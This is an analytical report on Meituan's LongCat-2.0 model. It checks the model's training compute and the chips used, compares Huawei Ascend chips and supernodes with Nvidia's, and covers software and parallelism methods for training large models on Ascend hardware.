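According to Meituan's launch post, the block method is active only for certain ultra-long tasks. The indexer also needs its own training, with a warm-up phase in which it learns to imitate the choices full attention would make. The team had to write a deterministic operator to measure the difference between the indexer's choices and those of full attention. Even with these savings, one device couldn't hold a million-token text during training. Tabbit reports that Meituan split single texts across more than 512 devices, leaving fewer than 2,000 tokens on each.

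The released version may not support the advertised context length of a million tokens. Nugraha found a limit of 262,144 tokens in its configuration file, and a setting that could extend it to about 983,000. Meituan's paid service accepts up to a million.

### Does the account add up?

By the usual estimate, LongCat-2.0 took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train. Meituan says the run lasted "more than a month" on over 50,000 chips. If that means 35 days, each chip did

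(1.0 × 10²⁵) / (50,000 × 35 × 86,400 s) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second,

or 67 trillion. Most reports identify the chip as Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has a peak of about 752 trillion. That makes the model FLOP utilisation about 9%. A run of 31 days would raise it to 10%, and one of 45 days would lower it to 7%.

Yet xyzlabs puts Meituan's utilisation at over 30%. At that rate, 50,000 Ascend 910Cs would have finished the run in about ten days, and 15,000 could have finished it in 35 days. The 9% and 30% figures can't both be right for the whole run.

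Part of the gap may come from how Meituan counts chips. It says its devices have much less than 80 gigabytes of memory. A 910C has 128 gigabytes, split evenly between two processor dies, so Meituan may be counting each die as a device. If so, its 50,000 "chips" were only 25,000 complete 910Cs, and the cluster's utilisation was twice as high.

| What the 50,000 are | Peak speed of each (operations a second) | Utilisation over 35 days | Days needed at 30% utilisation |
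|---|---|---|---|
| Complete 910C chips | 752 trillion | 9% | 10 |
| Single dies, two to a chip | 376 trillion | 18% | 21 |

Several other things could explain the rest. Meituan may have measured the 30% while training was running smoothly on short texts, whereas the month includes interruptions, slower stages and periods when some chips were doing other work. The chips may also have spent time recalculating intermediate results, which the standard formula doesn't count as useful work. A cluster that recalculated the whole forward pass would do 8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6, so utilisation of 18% would mean the chips were computing at 24% of their peak.

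The long texts don't explain much. If they came to 300 billion tokens, they were less than 1% of all the training tokens. Even if each of those tokens took ten times the usual computation, the whole run would need only about 8% more computation.

Meituan's other efficiency figures are all relative, so they don't settle the question. Meituan claims in its launch post over 35% more training throughput than "a naive implementation", and xyzlabs mentions a 1.5-fold improvement in utilisation. Raising utilisation from 6% to 9% or from 20% to 30% could produce either result.

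An early copy of Meituan's model page said that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-hours", but by August the page said "accelerator-days". The later version fits the rest of the account, since 50,000 devices running for 35 days make 1.75 million accelerator-days, or 42 million accelerator-hours. The earlier one was probably a slip. The launch post contains another slip, a reference to "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods". The figure of 50,000 chips is the credible one, because 10,000 superpods of 384 chips each would need 3.8 million chips, nearly as many as the 4 million or so AI accelerators that the whole Chinese market bought in 2025, according to the research firm IDC.

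The run still looks possible, because the cluster had several times the capacity required and Meituan didn't have to reach any unusual speed. The calculation does support China AI Dispatch's view that the run proves such training is possible but doesn't prove it was cheap or efficient. A company with a free choice of hardware might well have done it differently.

### What can outsiders check?

LongCat-2.0's size and design are not in doubt, because outsiders can check the model itself. On launch day Meituan was still promising that the files were "coming soon", but Nugraha was able to examine them by early August. The full-precision version takes up 3.55 terabytes. At two bytes per parameter, that is nearly 1.8 trillion parameters, slightly more than Meituan claims, perhaps because its total leaves out some auxiliary parts. Other developers have since converted the weights to smaller formats,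 as in pipenetwork's *LongCat-2.0-2bit*, a conversion that requires working out how the model is built.

It is very unlikely that Meituan started from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is the same size, though some early readers wondered whether it had. Both companies previewed their models on the same day in April, and DeepSeek made the V4 weights public only later, so Meituan can't have started from those public weights. The two designs also differ in their experts and embeddings.

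The hardware is much harder to check, but there is indirect and fairly strong evidence that the chips came from Huawei. Shen reports that Meituan, in a WeChat post, credited Huawei's communication library, HCCL, with making training more stable. HCCL passes data between Huawei's Ascend chips, so a team using another company's chips would have little reason to install it.

The size of the supernodes supports the same conclusion. Meituan describes supernodes of up to 48 machines, and Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which uses the 910C, joins 384 processors, which would be eight in each of 48 machines. Huawei's larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD is a less likely candidate because of its timing. Huawei first showed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, and Meituan had a working preview months before that.

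This evidence shows that Meituan had Ascend chips and used them in training. It doesn't rule out that the team also used Nvidia hardware for some of the work, such as early experiments or generating practice data for post-training. The weights don't settle the question, because they also run on Nvidia chips. When Nugraha checked, the only setup that the recommended software's developers had marked as verified used eight Nvidia B300s.

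Other companies could confirm more. Meituan has no self-built data centres, so Tech Buzz China thinks it probably leased the cluster. If so, the cluster's owner knows which chips are in it and when Meituan used them. Huawei would know too, but it has an interest in the story being true.

Meituan's deterministic operators would also let an auditor check whether LongCat-2.0 was trained on Ascend chips. Meituan could provide two copies of the model saved a few minutes apart, along with the training text used between them. The auditor would repeat those training steps on Ascend chips and compare the results. An exact match would be strong evidence, because different hardware usually rounds differently. However, the audit would cover only the repeated steps, and Meituan would have to share its training data and software, which there is no sign it has offered to do.

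### How good is the model?

Meituan published scores on ten tests when it launched the model on 30 June 2026, and the table shows six of them. SWE-bench Pro tests programming, and Terminal-Bench tests work at a computer's command line. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, and IFEval tests whether it follows explicit instructions. IMO-AnswerBench contains olympiad mathematics problems, and GPQA-diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

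| Test | LongCat-2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 59.5 | 58.6 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.8 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 78.9 |
| BrowseComp | 79.9 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
| IFEval | 90.0 | 95.0 | 96.1 | 86.0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 81.8 | 79.5 | 90.0 | 75.3 |
| GPQA-diamond | 88.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 92.4 |

LongCat-2.0's widely reported lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro is only 0.9 points, which is too small to mean much. On a test of 700 tasks, that would be about six tasks. Meituan ran most of LongCat-2.0's tests itself, took most rival models' scores from their developers' reports, and says it corrected "problematic tasks" in SWE-bench. Small differences in setup could easily account for the gap.

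The ten-point gap to Claude Opus 4.8 is much harder to explain away. LongCat-2.0 beats Opus 4.8 on three of the ten tests, and Meituan designed one of those three. It looks strongest in programming and weakest in science questions and web search. The table also leaves out every other open Chinese model, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, even though developers who want downloadable weights would be choosing among those models.

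There is little independent evidence of how good LongCat-2.0 is. In early July it was still missing from the major independent evaluations, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. OpenRouter's measurements, which Tabbit summarises, mainly cover how well the service works. They show a typical speed of 29 tokens a second and errors in 0.9% of the model's calls to outside tools.

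The Owl Alpha users give a better idea of what the model is like. Most of them formed an opinion before they knew who had made it, so Meituan's name and the story about Chinese chips could not have influenced them. One user, who had put 3.6 billion tokens through it, found it less clever than the leading models at puzzles and one-off questions, but very good at making a plan and sticking to it over a long task. Another used it in a live project and said it ignored instructions and was worse than a much older, cheaper Google model. Nugraha concludes that "dependable workhorse" is a fair description.

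LongCat-2.0 probably wasn't the best Chinese model for programming when it came out. According to xyzlabs' summary of their feedback, developers rated it slightly above GLM-5.1 but below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, less than half as many as LongCat-2.0. Its larger size therefore gave it no obvious advantage in quality.

LongCat-2.0 has fallen further behind since then. By December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models than the ones in Meituan's table, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open model with more than twice as many active parameters. The gap is hard to measure exactly because developers keep changing which tests they report. When Nugraha wrote in August, for example, Anthropic had published no SWE-bench score for Claude Opus 5. But LongCat-2.0 was already well behind Opus 4.8 in programming, its strongest area, so it is now at least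 a generation behind the leading American models.

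## How do Chinese chips and clusters compare with Nvidia's?

Huawei's newest training chip, the Ascend 950DT, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei compensates by linking more chips into each system. This works, but it uses more electricity and adds more parts that can fail. Huawei's software is also behind Nvidia's, though a lab with very good engineers can now work around much of the gap.

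### Chip against chip

A chip calculates faster when each number is stored in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, but the numbers are less precise. Developers train large models mainly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers and use 4-bit numbers mostly for inference.

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions that share a processor design. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech to customers, Huawei's Eric Xu (2025) said the 950PR was for recommendation systems and the first part of inference, when a model reads the user's request. Its memory is cheap and fairly slow. The 950DT has faster memory and is meant for training and for writing the answer.

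The table compares both with the older 910C and Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and the B300. Most figures come from the research group Epoch AI. The GB200 figures are derived from ratios that Patel, Nishball and Xie calculated for whole Huawei and Nvidia systems in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025). The higher speed for the 910C is from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

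| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Blackwell | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 752–800 | up to 486 | up to 547 | about 2,500 (GB200) | Blablová and Rahman; Tom's Hardware; Huawei's specifications for the 950; Patel and colleagues |
| 8-bit speed | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 5,000 (GB200) | Xu; twice the 16-bit speed for the GB200 |
| 4-bit speed | – | 2,000 | 2,000 | 13,500 (B300) | Epoch AI |
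| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 128 | 144 or 96 | about 190 (GB200) | Epoch AI; Patel and colleagues |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 8 | Epoch AI |
| Link speed, each way (terabytes a second) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Epoch AI |
| Power per chip, including its share of the network (GB200 = 1) | about 0.77 | – | – | 1 | Patel and colleagues |

*Speeds are in trillions of operations a second. "About" marks a calculated figure, and a dash means that no comparable figure is available.*

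The newer 950DT is slower than the 910C at 16-bit arithmetic. Huawei cut the area of each processor die from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks it did this because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, which matters more now that Huawei relies more on a Chinese factory. A team that moves from the 910C to the 950DT gets faster arithmetic only if it trains with 8-bit numbers, which increase rounding errors. Xu says Huawei's own 8-bit format, HiF8, is almost as precise as a standard 16-bit one.

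By Epoch AI's figures, the B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit precision. The gap is somewhat smaller at the precisions developers use for training. A GB200 is about three times as fast as a 910C at 16 bits and about five times as fast as a 950DT at 8 bits.

Chinese chips can trail Nvidia's by more in practice than on paper. The 910C's rated 16-bit speed is about three-quarters of the H100's, but xpu.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void* puts its inference performance at about 60% of the H100's.

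The Ascend's lower price narrows the gap. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. That makes the Ascend a better buy for inference, where a chip spends much of its time reading from memory, than for pre-training, which needs far more arithmetic for each byte read.

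The gap in chip speed is likely to widen. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has almost three times Blackwell's memory bandwidth and twice its link speed. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead on paper to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, is likely to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024.

### How a supernode works

In an ordinary cluster, a chip can't directly read the memory of a chip in another machine. Software on one machine packs the data into a message, a network card sends it, and software on the other machine unpacks it. A supernode gives all the memory in the system a single set of addresses, so a chip can read or write another chip's memory much as it would its own. Huawei calls its protocol for this UnifiedBus. Data still takes longer to arrive from a distant chip than from local memory, but the chips spend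 less time on packing and unpacking.

A larger supernode suits mixture-of-experts models because engineers can spread the experts across more chips, so each chip has fewer to store and run. Epoch AI notes that the resulting traffic is mostly very small messages. For these, latency matters more than bandwidth, which helps Huawei.

The physical links are difficult to build at this size. According to Xu, copper cables can connect two cabinets at most. Optical fibre reaches much further, but it needs a module at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back, and these modules are less reliable than copper. Huawei addressed this by detecting faults within about 100 nanoseconds and switching the traffic to another path. Xu claims that this and redesigned components made optical links 100 times more reliable, over distances of more than 200 metres.

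Huawei launched the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD in March 2025. It joins up to 384 Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei's cloud business rents it out as CloudMatrix 384. Patel and colleagues describe a system of 16 racks, 12 with 32 chips each and four with switches. It needs 6,912 optical modules, or 18 for every chip. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has 72 chips in a single rack and connects them with copper. Nvidia had announced a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

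Which design is faster depends on how many chips need to exchange data. Suppose a chip has to send one gigabyte to another:

- Within an Nvidia rack, at 0.9 terabytes a second, this takes about 1.1 milliseconds.
- Between two Nvidia racks the speed drops to 0.1 terabytes a second, so it takes 10 milliseconds.
- Within CloudMatrix 384, at 0.4 terabytes a second, it takes 2.5 milliseconds to reach any of the other 383 chips.

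Nvidia's design is better unless the heaviest traffic has to spread beyond groups of 72 chips, in which case Huawei's is better.

### Total speed and energy: a worked comparison

CloudMatrix 384 can do 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. According to Patel and colleagues, it draws 4.1 times as much power as an NVL72 and uses 2.5 times as much energy per operation. Its total speed must therefore be

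4.1 / 2.5 = 1.64 times that of the NVL72,

which puts the NVL72 at about 183 quadrillion operations a second. Huawei gets 1.64 times the speed from 5.3 times as many chips.

To turn the power ratio into energy, assume that the NVL72 draws 140 kilowatts. CloudMatrix then draws 574. Dividing power by speed gives the energy for one operation, in joules:

E(NVL72) = 140,000 / (1.83 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 0.77 × 10⁻¹²

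E(CloudMatrix) = 574,000 / (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹²

A model like LongCat-2.0 takes about 10²⁵ operations to pre-train. At 30% utilisation, that would use about 18 gigawatt-hours on CloudMatrix systems and 7 on Nvidia's. If electricity costs ten US cents a kilowatt-hour, the difference is about $1.1 million, which is small compared with the $500 million that 25,000 accelerators would cost at $20,000 each.

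Patel and colleagues therefore regard the extra power as a real drawback but not a limit on China, which they think is short of chips but has enough electricity to run inefficient ones. Since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. The power calculation assumes equal utilisation, so the energy gap is larger if Huawei's chips are idle more of the time, as Meituan's figures suggest.

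### Thousands of chips in one supernode

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, is far bigger. It holds up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips in 160 cabinets and takes up 1,000 square metres.

Xu compared Huawei's supernode with the Rubin system that Nvidia planned for the same period, then called NVL144. He said Huawei's would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times as much computing power. But the 144 in Nvidia's name counted processor dies, and each Rubin chip has two. Huawei's supernode would therefore have about 114 times as many chips for 6.7 times the computing power, which makes each Nvidia chip about 17 times as fast as each Huawei chip. Seven Nvidia racks would match Huawei's 160 cabinets in raw speed, although the links between those racks would be slower than those inside them.

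Xu also said the new supernode would train models 17 times as fast as the Atlas 900. It has 21 times as many chips, so by Huawei's figures each chip would do slightly less training work than a 910C does in the older system. The comparison is rough, because training speed depends on the model and Xu didn't name one, but it is consistent with the 950DT's lower 16-bit speed.

In CloudMatrix 384 and in Nvidia's racks, every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't do this with the 8,192 chips in the larger network, so it arranges them in levels: 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods to a supernode. Data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested, so it may arrive much more slowly than the one terabyte a second in the table, which is how fast a 950DT can send data into the network. Huawei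 hasn't published figures for this slowdown, so outsiders can't tell how well the full supernode will work for training.

On 17 September 2026 Huawei launched a supernode based on its next chip, the Ascend 960. It has up to 4,096 chips and can do 8 quintillion 8-bit operations a second, according to a Beijing News report on 东方财富网. That matches the speed of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, using half as many chips. The new supernode has far fewer chips than the 960 supernode Xu described a year earlier, which was to have up to 15,488.

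The main change is that the optical modules sit close to the processor instead of in their normal place at the edge of the circuit board, so electrical signals have less far to travel. Huawei says that 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 conventional modules, which should mean far fewer parts to fail. The system is fully liquid-cooled and, like its predecessors, has a single set of memory addresses. Customers can connect several supernodes into a cluster of up to 512,000 chips, or a million with a different network layout. All of this is still a specification, because the 960 chips aren't due until early 2027.

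Labs may not need supernodes this large. DeepSeek, which works closely with Huawei, is helping it develop one with only 128 Ascend 950 chips.

### CUDA and CANN

Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, which includes a programming language, compilers, libraries of fast operators, and tools for finding out why a program is slow. Most AI software supports CUDA first, and a developer who runs into a problem can usually find someone who has already solved it.

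Epoch AI thinks much of this advantage comes from Nvidia's relationship with leading labs, which push the chips to their limits and find faults. Nvidia uses what it learns to improve both the software and the next chip. Huawei has had fewer demanding users. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

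CANN provides the same kinds of tools for Ascend chips. MindSpore runs on top of CANN and serves the same purpose as PyTorch, the most popular framework for building models. A lab with existing PyTorch code must either rewrite it for MindSpore or use an adapter that lets PyTorch run on Ascend.

Huawei has tried to attract developers by opening up its software. In 2025 Xu promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of the year, along with the interfaces to its compiler. Access to the source code lets customers repair a faulty operator themselves instead of waiting for Huawei. Huawei has also committed to giving outside developers 30,000 development boards and the computing power of five CloudMatrix systems (1,500 quadrillion operations a second) each year.

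Huawei has also made its Ascend chips easier to program. Earlier models applied each instruction to a large block of numbers. The 950 can also run many small threads, each with its own data, as CUDA programmers are used to doing. Wccftech attributes much of the interest in the 950PR to this CUDA-like programming style. The 950 can also read as little as 128 bytes of memory at a time, while its predecessors had to read at least 512. When a program needs 128 bytes from each of many scattered places, the older chips therefore fetch four times as much data as it can use. The smaller reads should help with sparse attention, whose scattered reads caused trouble for Meituan.

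### DeepSeek's tools for Ascend

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published Ascend versions of the tools it uses on Nvidia chips. The most important is TileLang, a language for writing operators. A programmer describes a calculation in terms of tiles, small blocks of a matrix that fit in a chip's fastest memory, and the compiler turns the description into instructions for the chip.

According to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, DeepSeek had already used TileLang on Nvidia hardware for most of the operators in its V4 training. It says that every TileLang operator it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. The release also includes five libraries:

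- DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in training.
- DeepEP moves data between large numbers of chips.
- FlashMLA handles sparse attention.
- TileKernels covers other calculations and memory operations.
- DeepSelect picks out the data that a later step needs.

龙's *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限* describes TileLang as a Chinese counterpart to CUDA. But TileLang covers only part of what CUDA does, and it doesn't replace CANN, because its Ascend version generates code in Huawei's own low-level language. It is useful because a lab can write an operator in much the same way for Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Meituan's team spent about three years adapting and testing its software for domestic chips, and a lab starting now could reuse some of DeepSeek's work.

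DeepSeek says its components came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests. Those tests measured individual operators and communication, so they don't show how well a cluster would hold up over weeks of pre-training. DeepSeek hasn't yet announced a full run on Ascend, but it reportedly plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main training hardware for its next model (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

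DeepSeek has gone further with inference. In a two-hour sample of live traffic on the Ascend 950, its V4.1 Flash model took a median of 277 milliseconds to begin an answer and then wrote about 138 tokens a second for each user, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Requests averaged 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed and stored most of those tokens, so it had much less to compute.

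Analysts disagree about how far Huawei's software is behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Shan and Patel (*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026) call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027.

The launch of DeepSeek V4 in April supports the more favourable view. Huawei demonstrated working inference that day, while SemiAnalysis, the firm that Shan and Patel write for, found that Nvidia's inference software ran the model poorly and had to repair part of the software. But Huawei had DeepSeek's help, and the two companies now work so closely that DeepSeek is influencing the design of future Ascend chips, according to two people who spoke to The Information for *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. Epoch AI's view is probably closer to what an ordinary lab would find without that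 help.

Huawei doesn't claim to have caught up in training. In September, its head of computing products, Zhang Xiwei, said the main task for the next one or two generations of chips was to get China's leading models to train on Ascend from the start.

### What SemiAnalysis measured

Shan and Patel also tested a 950PR, the inference version. It uses the same processor dies as the 950DT, so much of what they found about the layout should apply to both.

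The chip had 28 working units, compared with 36 in a complete 950. Each unit has one "cube" core for multiplying matrices and two "vector" cores for other calculations. Most dies have defects, so Huawei switches off the faulty or weak parts and sells the chips in several versions. Nvidia does this too, but Shan and Patel report that Huawei also sorts the memory by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Huawei rates the 28-unit version at 804 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a fifth less than the round figure in Xu's speech.

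One of the tests shows why the number of units matters to programmers. Shan and Patel had the chip follow a chain of memory addresses, each of which contained the location of the next. The chip can't fetch such data in advance, so the test reveals how long each read takes. They then divided the work into more and more blocks:

| Blocks of work | Time per read (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|
| Up to 18 | about 134 |
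| 56 | 182 |
| 64 | 391 |

The 28 units have 56 vector cores in total, so 56 blocks can run at once. If there are 64 blocks, the last eight wait for a second round, which leaves 48 cores idle. A version with 32 units would have 64 vector cores and could run all 64 blocks at once. Software that runs well on one version of the 950 may therefore waste time on another, which is awkward for an operator that mixes versions in one cluster.

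A core's location on the chip also affects performance. When Shan and Patel timed reads from every core, the cores fell into two groups that matched the two processor dies. Some neighbouring units also share resources and slow each other down. A good compiler can plan for this, but Huawei or its customers have to get that right too.

The chip drew 203 watts with no program running. Huawei rates a card with a 28-unit 950PR at under 600 watts, so an idle chip may use a third as much power as a busy one. A cluster of 50,000 idle chips would draw about 10 megawatts, so poor utilisation wastes electricity as well as time.

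### Other Chinese training chips

Huawei has several domestic rivals, but there is much less evidence about how their chips perform in training. Baidu's Kunlun has the strongest record among them, as it was used to train the Qianfan-VL models and possibly ERNIE 5.1. No developer claiming to have trained a trillion-parameter model on domestic chips has said it used Alibaba's Zhenwu chip. Moore Threads, a Beijing GPU maker, has reportedly used a cluster of 10,000 chips to train a 236-billion-parameter model, about a seventh the size of LongCat-2.0.

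Several of these companies can adapt quickly to a new model, at least for inference. Moore Threads, Cambricon and Hygon all had DeepSeek V4 running on their chips on the day of its release, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Moving training to another company's chips takes more work. Each company has its own low-level software, so a lab that has adapted its code to Ascend would have to redo much of that work. DeepSeek hopes that other chipmakers will follow the example of its Ascend version of TileLang. If they do, labs will find it easier to switch between Chinese suppliers, and Huawei could lose some of the advantage that DeepSeek has helped it build.

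## How do engineers get a very large model to train efficiently on Ascend chips?

Engineers divide a very large model among many chips so that it fits in their memory, then try to reduce the time the chips spend waiting for one another. Two Chinese teams have published detailed accounts of doing this on Huawei's Ascend 910C. Researchers in Shenzhen post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro and almost tripled their chips' utilisation. China Telecom pre-trained a smaller model, Xing4.1-Preview, on 8,192 chips. Many of their methods should help with trillion-parameter pre-training, but neither account covers a complete run at that scale.

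### Why the model has to be split

During training, a common recipe stores 16 bytes for every parameter:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 for its gradient, the correction that the current batch of text suggests
- 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, so that tiny corrections don't disappear in rounding
- 8 for the two running averages that the optimiser (the program that updates the parameters) keeps

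For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, that makes

(1.6 × 10¹²) × 16 bytes = 25.6 terabytes,

which would fill the memory of 200 chips with 128 gigabytes each.

The chips also need memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that they reuse in the backward pass. In Xing4.1-Preview, one of these results takes up 512 megabytes per layer on each device, according to China Telecom's technical report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). Storing that one result for all 45 layers would take about 24 gigabytes per device.

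A "device" here is half a chip, because Ascend software treats the two dies of a 910C as separate devices with 64 gigabytes of memory each. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on the training software that China Telecom uses, counts 768 devices in 384 chips. This makes it more likely that Meituan's 50,000 "chips" were also single dies. In one test in the paper, each die did 67 trillion useful operations a second, or 19% of its peak. Meituan's published figures imply almost exactly the same speed for each of its devices. The match is partly luck, but it means LongCat-2.0's training speed would be quite ordinary if Meituan was counting dies.

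### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and works on different text. At the end of each step, the groups average their gradients so the copies stay identical. This speeds up training but saves no memory. A variant called sharding reduces memory use by having each chip store only a slice of every layer. Just before a layer runs, the chips collect the missing slices from one another, and discard them afterwards.

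Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. Four chips might each multiply by a quarter of a large matrix and then combine their results. They do this several times in every layer, so they need very fast links between them.

In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group, as on an assembly line. The groups exchange little data, but the last group has nothing to do at the start of a step and the first has to wait near the end. If there are p groups and the software divides the batch into m parts, the idle share of the time is

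(p − 1) / (m + p − 1).

With four groups and eight parts, that is 3/11, or 27%. Dividing the batch into 32 parts would reduce it to 9%.

Expert parallelism puts a model's experts on different chips, which creates a lot of traffic as tokens travel to their experts and back. Xing4.1-Preview represents each token as 4,096 two-byte numbers, or about 8 kilobytes, and sends it to eight experts in 43 of its layers. If all eight are on other chips, each layer sends out eight copies of the token and gets back eight results of the same size, for a total of 131 kilobytes. Over the forward and backward passes through those 43 layers, the traffic comes to about 11 megabytes per token.

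Sending this takes about 28 microseconds at a 910C supernode's link speed of 0.4 terabytes a second. A chip at 30% utilisation takes about 450 microseconds to do the arithmetic for the token, so the traffic adds about 6% to the time. Over links a tenth as fast, it would add more than 60%. The transfers are also hard to schedule, because a token's destination is unknown until the router chooses it.

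Large training runs usually combine several of these methods. Engineers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links, but the best combination depends on the model and the cluster.

### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen team ran its system, SLAI T-Rex, on about 1,000 chips. The system is named after the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, one of Huawei's partners in the project. The team wanted to make DeepSeek's model better at operations research, which includes turning a business problem, such as planning deliveries, into equations that a computer can solve.

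*SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team started with an existing open-source training recipe and raised its utilisation from 11.67% to 34.22%. Press reports in June gave 34.9%, perhaps because they described a different version of the system.

The researchers found that communication took up 52% of the total time. Tensor and data parallelism accounted for 25%, the pipeline for 19%, and traffic between experts for less than 8%. They credit the small share for expert traffic to the supernode's fast links.

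The team therefore concentrated on the other traffic. It split the attention matrices between two devices, where a simpler setup would have needed four, and didn't split individual experts at all. This meant fewer exchanges and larger matrices, which the chips handle more efficiently. The team kept a pipeline of eight groups but gave each group several small blocks of layers instead of one large block, so work reaches the last group sooner and the idle periods are shorter.

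The team considered a variant of DeepSeek's pipeline method, which overlaps expert communication with computation. But it would have roughly doubled the memory needed for parameters and gradients, when the devices were already using 52 to 55 of their 64 gigabytes. It would also have saved little time, because expert communication caused little delay to begin with.

The team made two other changes to use time or memory that was being wasted. Devices must coordinate how many tokens each will send before the tokens can go to their experts, and they used to sit idle during this step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has a shared expert that processes every token regardless of the router, so the team ran that expert during the wait. The team also moved the optimiser's data, which makes up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, to the host machines' memory. While a device updates one portion of this data, it loads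 the next and sends the previous one back.

### Rewriting the slow routines

A single training step launched 206,503 routines on the profiled hardware. More than half finished in under 20 microseconds, and these short routines together took only 2% of the computing time. Many just copied data or converted numbers between formats. The team merged chains of these small routines into larger ones that keep intermediate results in the chip's fast local memory.

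The backward pass of sparse attention took 17% of the computing time, more than any other operation. The chip's calculating units were busy for less than a tenth of that time, and the rest went mainly on moving data and working out where to find it. Neighbouring tokens attend to almost exactly the same earlier parts of the text, but the old routine fetched the data again for every token. The new routine handles several tokens at once and reads their shared data once for the whole group.

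An AI agent called AuraKernel did much of this work. It edits a routine, compiles it, checks that the answers are still correct and times it on a real Ascend chip. A new version replaces the best one so far only if it is at least 2% faster.

| Routine | Speed-up, forward pass | Speed-up, backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 1.09–1.23 times | 1.21–1.24 times |
| Indexer that selects tokens for attention | – | 1.16–1.21 times |
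| Normalisation, which keeps numbers in a workable range | 11.9 times | 3.4 times |
| Activation function inside the experts | 8.9 times | 3.3 times |
| Encoding of each token's position | 2.3 times | 3.5 times |
| Mixing of the signals that pass between layers | 2.7–3.0 times | 1.9 times |

*A dash means that the paper gives no figure.*

The biggest speed-ups in the table don't necessarily save the most time. Making the activation function almost nine times as fast saved about 1.3 seconds, out of roughly 40 seconds of computing in the profiled step. A 1.24-fold speed-up in the backward pass of attention saved about as much, because that routine took much longer to begin with. Merging small routines saved about 6.7 seconds in total. Faster routines therefore can't explain most of the near-tripling in utilisation, which probably came from less communication and waiting.

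### What the Shenzhen run proves

Training raised the model's average score on four operations-research tests from 70.2% to 77.3%, with no broad decline on general tests. This is good evidence that the new routines calculate correctly, because a model trained on faulty gradients would be unlikely to improve at the intended task.

The evidence of stability is more limited. 快科技 reported that the main run completed its roughly 1,500 steps without skipping any or producing an invalid number, but the stability test that *SLAI T-Rex* describes in detail used DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash model, on 128 devices for 800 steps.

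About 1,500 steps of post-training do not show that pre-training works. At 27 seconds a step and 34.9% utilisation, 1,000 chips would do

1,500 × 27 s × 0.349 × 1,000 × (752 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²² operations,

about a thousandth of what Meituan needed to pre-train LongCat-2.0. A fault that occurs once a week would probably not appear in a run of eleven hours.

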